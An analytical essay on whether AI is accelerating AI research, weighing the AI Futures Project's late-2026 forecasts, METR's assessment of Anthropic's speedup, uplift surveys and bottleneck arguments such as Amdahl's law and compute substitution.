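The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), came out on 10 November 2026 and covers two milestones.

The first milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, meaning AI so capable that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than have a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. All the forecasters now think this will probably happen in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately and substantially slow development. The second milestone is AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, which would be enough to automate all white-collar work. They give that a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

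A superhuman AI researcher, as the AI Futures Project defines it, would be close to what Benaich predicts for October 2027. Benaich's prediction is presumably harder to meet in one way, because the AI team would face people who also use AI, while the definition compares AI with people who have none. It is easier in another way, because it requires only one victory rather than a system that could replace a whole research staff.

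The main reason for the new dates is METR's report. From it, Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone is speeding up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November and only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

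They then used six methods to estimate the date. One uses Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend self-reported uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
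| Extend the growing uplift that comes with each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model, if software improvements alone can sustain the loop | Sometime in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Project's own model, using only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The extrapolations of research taste, uplift and automation levels all leave out any further speedup from automation. If the feedback loop is real, the dates they give are too late, which is partly why the forecasters lean towards 2027. The forecasters also acknowledge that staff may overestimate their own uplift, which could make the dates too early.

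The February 2027 date deserves less weight than the others. The project's model simulates many possible futures, and for this date the forecasters kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. In Kokotajlo's version, fewer than one in twenty-five met that condition. Those futures may resemble the real one, or the model may be wrong in a way that makes all its futures a poor guide. Lifland and colleagues looked into why the model had failed but could not reach a firm conclusion. When they also required an acceleration of 1.2 times in May 2026, the dates moved later, because AI's contribution was growing more slowly at that point than in most of the futures they had kept.

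The six methods are also less independent than a table makes them look, because most of them rely on METR's assessment of Anthropic or on Anthropic's own figures. If something other than AI caused much of Anthropic's speedup, several of these dates would move later.

The project's forecasts have also moved a long way in both directions. In December 2025, the *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) put the median date for the full automation of coding three to five years later than the forecasters' median when *AI 2027* came out. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) then found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In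 August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them, before the large change three months later.

They deserve credit for publishing numbers and revising them when the evidence changes. But anyone who relied on the August forecast would have been badly surprised in November, and the November forecast could turn out to be just as unreliable.

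### How confident the holders of this view are

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, also thinks research could soon run itself. "There are no clear bottlenecks in the way," he writes of METR's findings, though he regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. He had expected much of the acceleration because people inside the companies had been describing it for months.

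Even so, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, below the AI Futures Project's estimate. He worries that some people now expect superintelligence in 2027 instead of treating it as a serious possibility. He reasons that when a process speeds itself up, a small difference in its acceleration can greatly change how soon it reaches a given point, and the past measurements are noisy. In the invented example at the start of this section, cutting each generation's time by 10% instead of 25% would stretch the first five generations from about three years to just over four.

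Some people who expect full automation much later still take the possibility seriously. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI will outdo every human expert before 2029 above 50%. Ege Erdil puts it at around 20%, even though his median date for full automation is 2040.

The forecast for AI that beats top experts at everything also assumes that an AI superhuman at AI research could become superhuman in other fields. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR studied only AI research, where a company already has the data, tools and expertise. An AI that was superhuman at building models might still lack the data it needed for other fields. This objection seems right, and it is a good reason to trust the 35% to 65% estimate less than the forecast for AI research. It doesn't affect the date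 for a superhuman AI researcher.

### The hardest tasks

A common objection is that the last remaining tasks may be the hardest to automate. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, expects AI to take over any task that people understand well enough to specify. People would still have to do the essential work between those tasks that is hard to formalise, so they would remain a bottleneck. Anthropic reports a gap between Claude's skill at running experiments and its skill at choosing goals, which is consistent with this view.

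The forecasters can reply that their methods already allow for hard tasks. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), for example, the automated share of research rises along an S-curve with the capability of the best AI, rather than with time. A fixed proportional improvement in AI takes the share from 50% to 73%. The same improvement again takes it to 88%, and then to 95%. On this curve, going from 90% to 99% takes slightly more improvement than going from 50% to 90%. The last tasks are harder to automate, but by then AI is doing most of the research, so each improvement may take less time.

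The predicted timing also depends heavily on the assumptions. METR's model, published in February 2026 before the evidence of acceleration at Anthropic, put 99% automation in about 2032. The S-curve drawn through Anthropic's two figures reaches 99% in mid-2027. The two percentages measure different things, since work that Claude leads under supervision isn't fully automated, but a five-year gap is still a reason to be wary of dates read off a curve.

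Lifland and colleagues answer the objection more directly by forecasting research taste itself. This is the right quantity to forecast because it is where people are supposed to keep their advantage. In the typical simulated future that passes their filter, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. If its taste keeps improving at the recent rate, it becomes good enough to replace the best researchers during 2027. But the September level comes from simulations by their forecasting model, so it isn't evidence that Claude had reached that level.

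Cotra's argument requires only that AI speeds up the people who do the last tasks, not that it can do those tasks itself, and that the speedup grows with each model. On her account, research could move several times faster while people still chose every goal. This answers the objection as it applies to the pace of progress, but leaves open whether research will run itself, because people who choose the goals are still running it.

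## The case that people and compute will keep setting the pace

Many people who build or study AI accept that agents are speeding up research, but expect human attention and the supply of compute to limit how fast it can go. Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, makes this case in detail in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026). He expects AI to become central to building AI, but thinks progress will be "more linear than exponential".

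Lambert doubts that agents can automate a broad enough range of research. They do well at improving one number, such as the loss, whereas the best researchers get many ideas to work together and watch many measures at once. He also expects diminishing returns from adding agents. One researcher can usefully direct three or four, and a few people can manage thirty or forty, but hardly anyone could think of 300 worthwhile tasks a day. Copies of similar models also tend to come up with similar ideas. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that if automation makes research inputs grow extremely fast, coordinating them could become a much more important limit. In the past, methods for putting many workers to use at once, such as teams of agents, have usually improved quickly enough that a shortage of inputs mattered more.

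Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology". They expect it to matter as much as the industrial revolution, but to take decades of gradual adaptation. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan compares it with electricity. Factory owners who swapped steam engines for electric power gained little, and it took 40 years to work out how to rearrange factories around the new technology. This argument is mainly about the wider economy, and an AI company can reorganise itself much faster than a factory could. His account of software engineering is more relevant to AI research. He estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the job to begin with. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing, integrating and maintaining it, and AI has not shortened those parts.

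### Amdahl's law

If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, Amdahl's law gives:

speedup of the whole = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 90 spent coding and running experiments and 10 spent choosing the experiments and judging the results. If AI does the first part ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days, which is about 5.3 times as fast overall. Even if AI cut the 90 days to nothing, the other 10 would remain, so the project could never go more than ten times as fast.

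| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI is 10 times as fast | AI is 100 times as fast | AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Narayanan estimates that software engineering would be only 1.5 times as fast if AI wrote code instantly. He thinks the other parts of the job may be growing as code becomes easier to produce. If they grew by 20%, the speedup would fall to 1.25 times.

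People also keep checking the work because agents are unreliable. Suppose an agent succeeds on 70% of tasks. If those are always the same tasks, a company can hand them over completely. If the agent might fail on any task, someone has to check them all. Narayanan's team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

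Amdahl's law is less useful as a forecast, because it assumes that the share of work left to people stays the same. In the economic model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the share that only people can do shrinks as technology improves. If each 1% improvement shrinks that share by 1%, doubling the level of technology halves the share and doubles the maximum speedup Amdahl's law allows. If each 1% improvement shrinks it by only 0.1%, halving the share takes roughly a thousandfold improvement. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a review of the evidence, finds indirect support for a similar conclusion, that an intelligence explosion could happen even if some tasks remain hard to automate, as long as AI takes over the others fast enough. Anthropic's index can't settle this, because Claude may be able to lead tasks next year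 that it doesn't lead today.

### Can more thinking replace experiments?

An AI company could automate every human task and still have to wait for its experiments to finish. How much the waiting would slow it down depends on how well extra research labour, from people or AI, can make up for a shortage of compute.

Economists measure how easily compute and researchers can replace each other with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. Suppose compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies respond by using 2% more compute per researcher, σ is 2. When σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and a company short of compute can compensate with more labour, for instance by designing better experiments or learning more from small ones. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra labour soon achieves little without more compute, or nothing at all if σ is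 0.

The standard formula, here with equal weights on the two inputs, is:

research effort = (½ × compute^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × labour^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The table shows the factor by which research effort would grow if labour increased and compute stayed fixed. The rows for 1 and 0 use the formula's limits.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | No ceiling |
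| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Cotra's estimate of uplift uses the row for 1. The 0.7 comes from a study of American manufacturing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a reply to the compute objection, quotes Epoch AI's use of that figure. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate for AI research but argued that complements are common enough elsewhere in the economy to inform expectations about AI. If AI research follows that pattern, a speedup driven by software alone would last only until compute ran short.

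Whitfill and Wu then tried to measure σ at AI companies. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), they show that if σ is below 1, software alone can produce an intelligence explosion only if better algorithms make further proportional improvements easier to find. But if that were true, human researchers could have set one off without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

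Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly records from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to pay over those years, and the companies used far more of it per employee. From this, the researchers estimated σ at 2.58, which would make compute a weak constraint.

Their other estimate counts experiments instead of raw compute, because a result from a small model may not hold for a large one. If a company's research compute and its biggest training run both grow a hundredfold, it can run only as many full-size experiments as before. These experiments became more expensive relative to pay, yet companies shifted spending from pay towards experiments, which suggests that they couldn't easily use people instead. The estimated σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so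 by this estimate extra labour alone would be almost useless.

The estimates conflict because they rest on different assumptions about what researchers need. The first is closer to the truth if small experiments are a good guide to large models, and the second is closer if new ideas have to be tested near full size.

The data are too weak to decide between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of full-size experiments constant for the whole decade, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also fragile. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing below 1, when they calculated the price of compute differently. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), who include Whitfill and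 Wu, call the findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

Even a reliable estimate for those years might not apply once AI had multiplied research labour a thousandfold. The formula is symmetrical, so someone who used the 0.7 row in 2014 would have concluded that no amount of extra compute could make the same staff more than five times as productive. That limit looks much too low given what researchers have since done with more compute, and the ceilings in the table may be too low for the same reason.

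Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The managers would be guessing, but they choose between researchers and compute every week.

Compute may matter again when a company applies its researchers' findings. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that better algorithms cut the compute needed for pretraining by a factor of about 2.5 a year at the largest scale, but only 1.5 at small scale. If the best new ideas help only in ever larger training runs, an automated laboratory with a fixed number of chips would eventually stop gaining from them. However, companies may have found ideas that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. AI researchers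 with a fixed supply of chips could look for ideas that don't need ever larger runs.

### A threshold for self-sustaining progress

Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether AI already helps enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. Their condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

return to research × gain in research productivity per ECI point × 6.5 > 1

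The return to research is how fast algorithms improve relative to how fast research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The 6.5 is the number of ECI points a model gains when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. Each extra ECI point therefore has to make research about 15% more productive.

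They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was still unclear whether AI helped engineers. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold uplift, which is about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching 15% per point would have required a more than ninefold uplift.

Different inputs can reverse this conclusion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites central estimates of the return to research between 1.2 and 1.9. At 1.9 the threshold drops to about 8%, and the reported uplift would already exceed it. But uplift measures only the effect on labour. If labour and compute matter equally and σ is 1, a fourfold uplift only doubles research effort, or adds about 4% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's figure is too high,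 but they also think the gain per point has been rising, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

An acceleration could also be real but temporary, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. If half the cost of training a model comes from a step that AI can make more efficient and half from a step that it can't, the total cost would fall quickly at first, but never by more than half.

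METR found a similar pattern when it tested how well agents can speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, then roughly levelled off once the run had cost a few thousand dollars. Returns to spending on human researchers fell much more slowly. The agents' curve comes from a single run, published in July 2026, and newer models may keep finding improvements for longer. Still, the result suggests that an agent's first few discoveries can be a poor guide to its long-run contribution.

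### Bottlenecks that have moved

People at Anthropic can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, so the company now has Claude review proposed changes too. When Anthropic ran the automated reviewer on old code, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. So AI can clear some of the review backlog it creates, though people would still have had to find most of those bugs. Anthropic also reports that working with Claude has produced far more ideas, tools and projects than the company can pursue.

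Scientists in other fields describe something similar. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who said AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) reports that 44% thought their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. Among those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output.

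A growing backlog isn't necessarily bad. A laboratory that used to test all ten of its ideas might now have fifty and test the best ten. If it chose well, it would make more discoveries, so research taste would become more valuable. But Codreanu and colleagues did not measure how good the hypotheses were, as Codreanu acknowledges in an interview with Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*. About half of the scientists also said AI had encouraged them towards safer projects. The sample came from online panels, which may contain too many frequent users of AI.

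AI researchers don't have to grow cells or wait for a clinical trial, so the survey only partly applies to them. Codreanu told Gamble that computational fields can complete the whole research cycle on a computer, but that compute, the cost of large simulations and the supply of good data still limit them. For AI companies, the equivalent of waiting for laboratory space would be waiting for chips.

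Scientists can report bottlenecks and still expect faster progress. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found that 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. The respondents were academics enrolled in a ChatGPT plan, so their optimism isn't surprising. It is also compatible with Amdahl's law, under which a bottleneck limits the gain from speeding up other steps but doesn't eliminate it.

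### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic describes three possible futures. In the first, AI stops improving much, either because current methods can't produce a great researcher's judgement or because chips and electricity run short. Anthropic considers this unlikely, since it has not yet seen progress slow on any capability it can measure. In the second, AI does most of the development while people choose the direction and judge the results, and the gains in efficiency compound. Anthropic thinks the evidence points to this one. The third, which it calls plausible, is full recursive self-improvement. The pace would then depend on compute and on how quickly AI found ways to use it more efficiently.

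Lambert and Narayanan could accept much of the scenario in which people remain in charge, but they would probably disagree with Anthropic about the size of the gains. Anthropic suggests that 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Under Amdahl's law, a hundredfold gain is possible only if the tasks left to people used to take up no more than 1% of the work, and a thousandfold gain only if they took up no more than 0.1%. Anthropic describes direction-setting as a "single-digit fraction" of the work. If that means 5%, the largest possible gain is twentyfold, and 100 people could do the work of at most 2,000. This would still transform the company, but larger gains would require AI to take over some of the direction-setting too.

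Anthropic anticipates the objection that the choices humans still make matter most. It replies that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and that most progress in between is incremental. Researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is already good at this kind of work. Anthropic therefore argues that progress will keep accelerating even if Claude never develops good research taste.

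The reply makes a persuasive case for a large increase in speed, but a much weaker one for continuing acceleration. If people's share stays at 5%, research can approach twenty times its original pace but not exceed it, however fast AI becomes. For the gains to keep compounding, that share has to keep shrinking, so AI would have to learn the judgement that, according to the reply, it doesn't need.

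Incremental research also needs a lot of compute, because trying something bigger requires a bigger run. Anthropic itself writes that large-scale progress depends mostly on the tools and resources that determine how many experiments a company can run and how quickly. This claim makes a good case for automating the work, but it also supports the view that compute will limit the pace.

Incremental work is also not always easy to hand over to AI. Lambert says that over 90% of the challenge in post-training, the stage after pretraining, is gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities. An agent told to raise one score could easily miss that damage. Anthropic's early tests of Claude's research judgement are too narrow to show whether Claude would do better.

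The reply is strongest over a short period. If breakthroughs come years apart, a company could go a year or two without one and still make rapid progress, much of it automated. That makes very fast progress in 2027 more plausible. It gives less support to Benaich's prediction, which requires the AI team to set its own agenda as well as carry it out.

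## Is AI already speeding up model development?

Both camps accept that AI does far more of the work inside AI companies than it did a year ago, but they disagree about whether the models improve any faster as a result. The companies have published plenty of figures on activity, such as how much code their engineers produce, and some on how productive their staff feel. There are far fewer figures on how fast the finished models are improving, though these matter most to the disagreement.

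### Code and experiments

Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic's engineers merge into the company's shared codebase, according to Tom's Hardware. This share alone is weak evidence of a speedup, since Claude might only be writing code the engineers would otherwise have written themselves. The eightfold rise in merged code per engineer is better evidence, because it means the engineers are producing more.

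The same article reports two tests of Claude's skill. On the hardest and least specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview, then unreleased, made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Claude probably hasn't sped up Anthropic's real training runs nearly as much, because skilled engineers have presumably already tuned the code for those runs. Anthropic published these figures days after it filed to go public, and no outsider had audited them.

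OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes similar changes at the company. It reports that researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and that they contribute code faster and run more experiments. OpenAI says it has met its goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

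Figures from November show more clearly how reliable such an intern is. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of tasks involving complex inference code, the software that runs a finished model. These results are consistent with the September claim, because a person who directs an agent for several days can correct it along the way. But an intern who failed more than half of their half-day assignments when left alone would need a lot of supervision, which would take up researchers' time.

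The November report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), sorts its measurements into inputs, process and outputs. The inputs include how much researchers use agents, what this costs relative to human labour, and how researchers divide their time. The outputs are lines of code changed, experiments, and an OpenAI version of the ECI. Only the ECI measures the models themselves. The other two measure what researchers produce, which is closer to an input for the company, because extra experiments are of little use if none of them improves the next model.

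Some OpenAI researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents, Udinmwen reports. At that rate, a year of working days would cost more than $5 million. OpenAI presumably thinks the agents are worth the money, but its spending doesn't show whether they speed up model development.

OpenAI writes that the overall pace of progress probably won't keep up with these metrics, because AI research has many potential bottlenecks. It still concludes that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress", partly because many of its staff have that impression.

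### How productive researchers feel

Anthropic surveyed 130 of its staff about working with Mythos Preview, and their median estimate was that AI let them produce four times as much. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, this would literally mean that Anthropic would be just as well off without its AI if its technical staff worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considered an effect that large very unlikely.

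An engineer could still honestly report four times the output if she counted tasks rather than their value. Suppose she used to spend an eight-hour day on one important task. With AI it takes her an hour, and she uses the other seven hours for seven tasks that were not worth doing before, each worth a quarter as much as the first. She now completes eight tasks a day instead of one, but her work is worth only 2.75 times as much.

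In a survey published in May 2026, METR tried to separate the effect of AI tools on speed from their effect on the value of work. Between February and April, it asked 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers how much faster AI made them at work and, in separate questions, how much more value they produced. METR considers such surveys a useful complement to other evidence but flawed, mainly because people find it hard to answer complicated questions about quantities.

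People can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI tools and others without. The tools made them about 20% slower, but afterwards the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

That result is now old, and METR has had trouble repeating the experiment. It started a new trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) explains why METR doesn't trust the data. More and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and they may well be the ones who gain most from it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who signed up. When a developer ran several agents at once, METR couldn't reliably measure how long each task took.

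The refusals probably made AI look less useful than it was. In its February progress report, METR (2026) took the new data as a sign that newer models do speed developers up, probably by more than the trial measured. Trials have therefore started to understate the speedup, which surveys tend to overstate.

The twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in October was for the company's most capable internal model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the figure is an average from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji reactions. METR treated it as very loose evidence. The rise from 4 to 12 may still be informative, since people who exaggerate by a constant amount would do so both times. But the two groups answered different questions, and people who enjoy working with AI may be more likely to vote in a Slack poll.

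### From code volume to uplift

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated uplift from the volume of code rather than from people's impressions. He argued that an eightfold increase in code makes an uplift of more than 2 plausible, because the natural logarithm of 8 is about 2.

A simple model shows why a logarithm might be the right way to convert code into value. Suppose engineers keep writing code until the next piece is no longer worth the effort. AI then cuts the effort to an eighth, and they respond by writing eight times as much. The last piece they now bother to write is worth about an eighth of what the last piece used to be worth. If the value falls smoothly, so that code at n times the old volume is worth 1/n as much per line, then the extra code is worth:

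∫₁⁸ (1/n) dn = ln 8 ≈ 2.08

One unit is the value of a day's code before AI. If writing code was half of an engineer's contribution, their total output rises from 1 to 1 + ½ × 2.08, or about 2. The result depends on how fast the value of extra code falls and how much of the job is writing code.

| Value per line at n times the old volume | Code is a third of the job | Code is half of the job |
|---|---|---|
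| The same as before | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| 1/n as much | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 1/n² as much | 1.3 | 1.4 |

The one-third share is Narayanan's estimate for software engineering. With that share, the uplift stays below 2 unless the value of extra code diminishes more slowly than under the logarithmic assumption.

Lines of code are also a poor measure of output. Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for how many lines they write, so its engineers have no obvious reason to pad their work, but Claude may write longer code than a person would for the same purpose. If Claude uses twice as many lines, the real increase is fourfold, and the uplift in the middle row falls to about 1.5 or 1.7. The estimate could also be too low, because AI helps with work that produces no code, such as reading results and planning experiments.

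Even a correct estimate of uplift would measure only how much more work researchers get done. The extra work might not lead to better models if experiments have to wait for chips or were never likely to succeed.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR's assessment of 5 November avoids most of these problems because it begins with how fast the models improved. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

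METR saw scores for models that Anthropic hadn't released and learned when each became available to most employees, so it could place them on the same timeline as the public models. This is a major advantage over outsiders, who can't see a model that is already helping with research inside the company. However, METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests for information.

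METR controlled its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. According to METR, Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic removed.

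METR reported this reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said that he had reached many of the same conclusions as METR, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

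Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the full case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. That is plausible, since METR says the hidden evidence informed its conclusions. But much of this evidence can be interpreted in several ways, so other experts who read it might reach a different conclusion.

### How much faster Anthropic's models are improving

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

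The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The interval reflects uncertainty in each model's score, but not uncertainty from METR's choices about which models to include and how to build the scale.

The choice of scale matters because an index of this kind has no natural unit. Suppose one model raises the score on a benchmark from 40% to 60%, and the next raises it to 80%. The second gain is larger if the remaining tasks are much harder, and about the same size if they aren't. A statistician has to make an assumption about how difficulty varies, and METR found that different assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

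When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do, which would be a reason to give the 1.4 less weight.

| Basis of the estimate | Current pace relative to the earlier pace |
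|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, using public and hidden evidence | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

All of these figures are above 1, which is fairly good evidence of some acceleration. They are much weaker evidence that the acceleration is large, because progress at 1.1 times the old rate would be hard to notice. The claim that the pace has doubled therefore depends heavily on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

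Anthropic also seems to have had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it is. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration across the industry when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On three measures of capability, reasoning models jumped once and then improved two to three times as fast as other models, but a fourth measure showed no acceleration. So a new way of training models can produce a large speedup, and whether the speedup appears can depend on the benchmark.

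Mythos Preview complicates the comparison further because it scored so much higher than Anthropic's earlier models. At the time, Anthropic credited the gains to human research, not to AI assistance. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, suggests the model may simply have been larger than its predecessors and trained with more compute. In that case, later progress might slow again, though perhaps not all the way to the old rate.

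Anthropic's unreleased models continue the faster trend, which makes it much harder to believe that Mythos Preview was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend. Someone could still argue this from the public models alone. According to Mowshowitz, the estimate rose from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document to about 1.9 with the recent internal models included.

A jump and a lasting acceleration could both have happened. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with Claude's help and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also fits quite well. METR's current trend is about 29 points a year, 1.9 times as steep as the earlier one, which implies that the earlier trend was about 15. Next year's gain would be about 29 points if the current trend continues, about 25 if the trend is 1.63 times as steep as before, and about 15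 if Mythos Preview was only a jump. dprkay is an anonymous forum user working from a published chart, but the check is sensible, and 1.63 times would still be a substantial speedup.

### How much of the speedup comes from AI

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident the acceleration isn't explained by faster growth in training compute, the most obvious alternative to AI. METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the speedup. Its guess is about 80%, with substantial uncertainty.

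Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have improved without AI, so any such percentage is a judgement, and Anthropic's staff don't agree on one. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the largest cause of the speedup, and both could be right about their own part of the company.

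A rough estimate of AI's effect is 80% of the increase in pace. If progress is twice as fast as before, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the earlier pace. The range of possible values is wide because METR is uncertain about both the speedup and AI's share of it.

| Overall pace | If AI caused half of the increase | If AI caused 80% of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.15 | 1.24 |
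| 2 times | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 3 times | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The top row is close to what some well-informed outsiders had predicted. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If METR's central estimate is right, such forecasts were much too low, but they are still reasonable for someone who gives more weight to the lowest public estimates.

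In either case, the pace of model improvement has roughly doubled, which is far less than the eightfold increase in code and the reported twelvefold personal speedup. People who expect bottlenecks would predict this gap, but it is also compatible with Cotra's argument that doubling the pace takes a very large labour uplift. The two views differ mainly on what happens next.

Brinsa notes that, according to METR, people still do most of the research with AI's help, but Anthropic's staff see the first hints of AI working more independently on parts of model training. METR also found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, so readers can't tell whether METR examined, for example, the supply of chips and found it sufficient, or just saw no sign of trouble yet.

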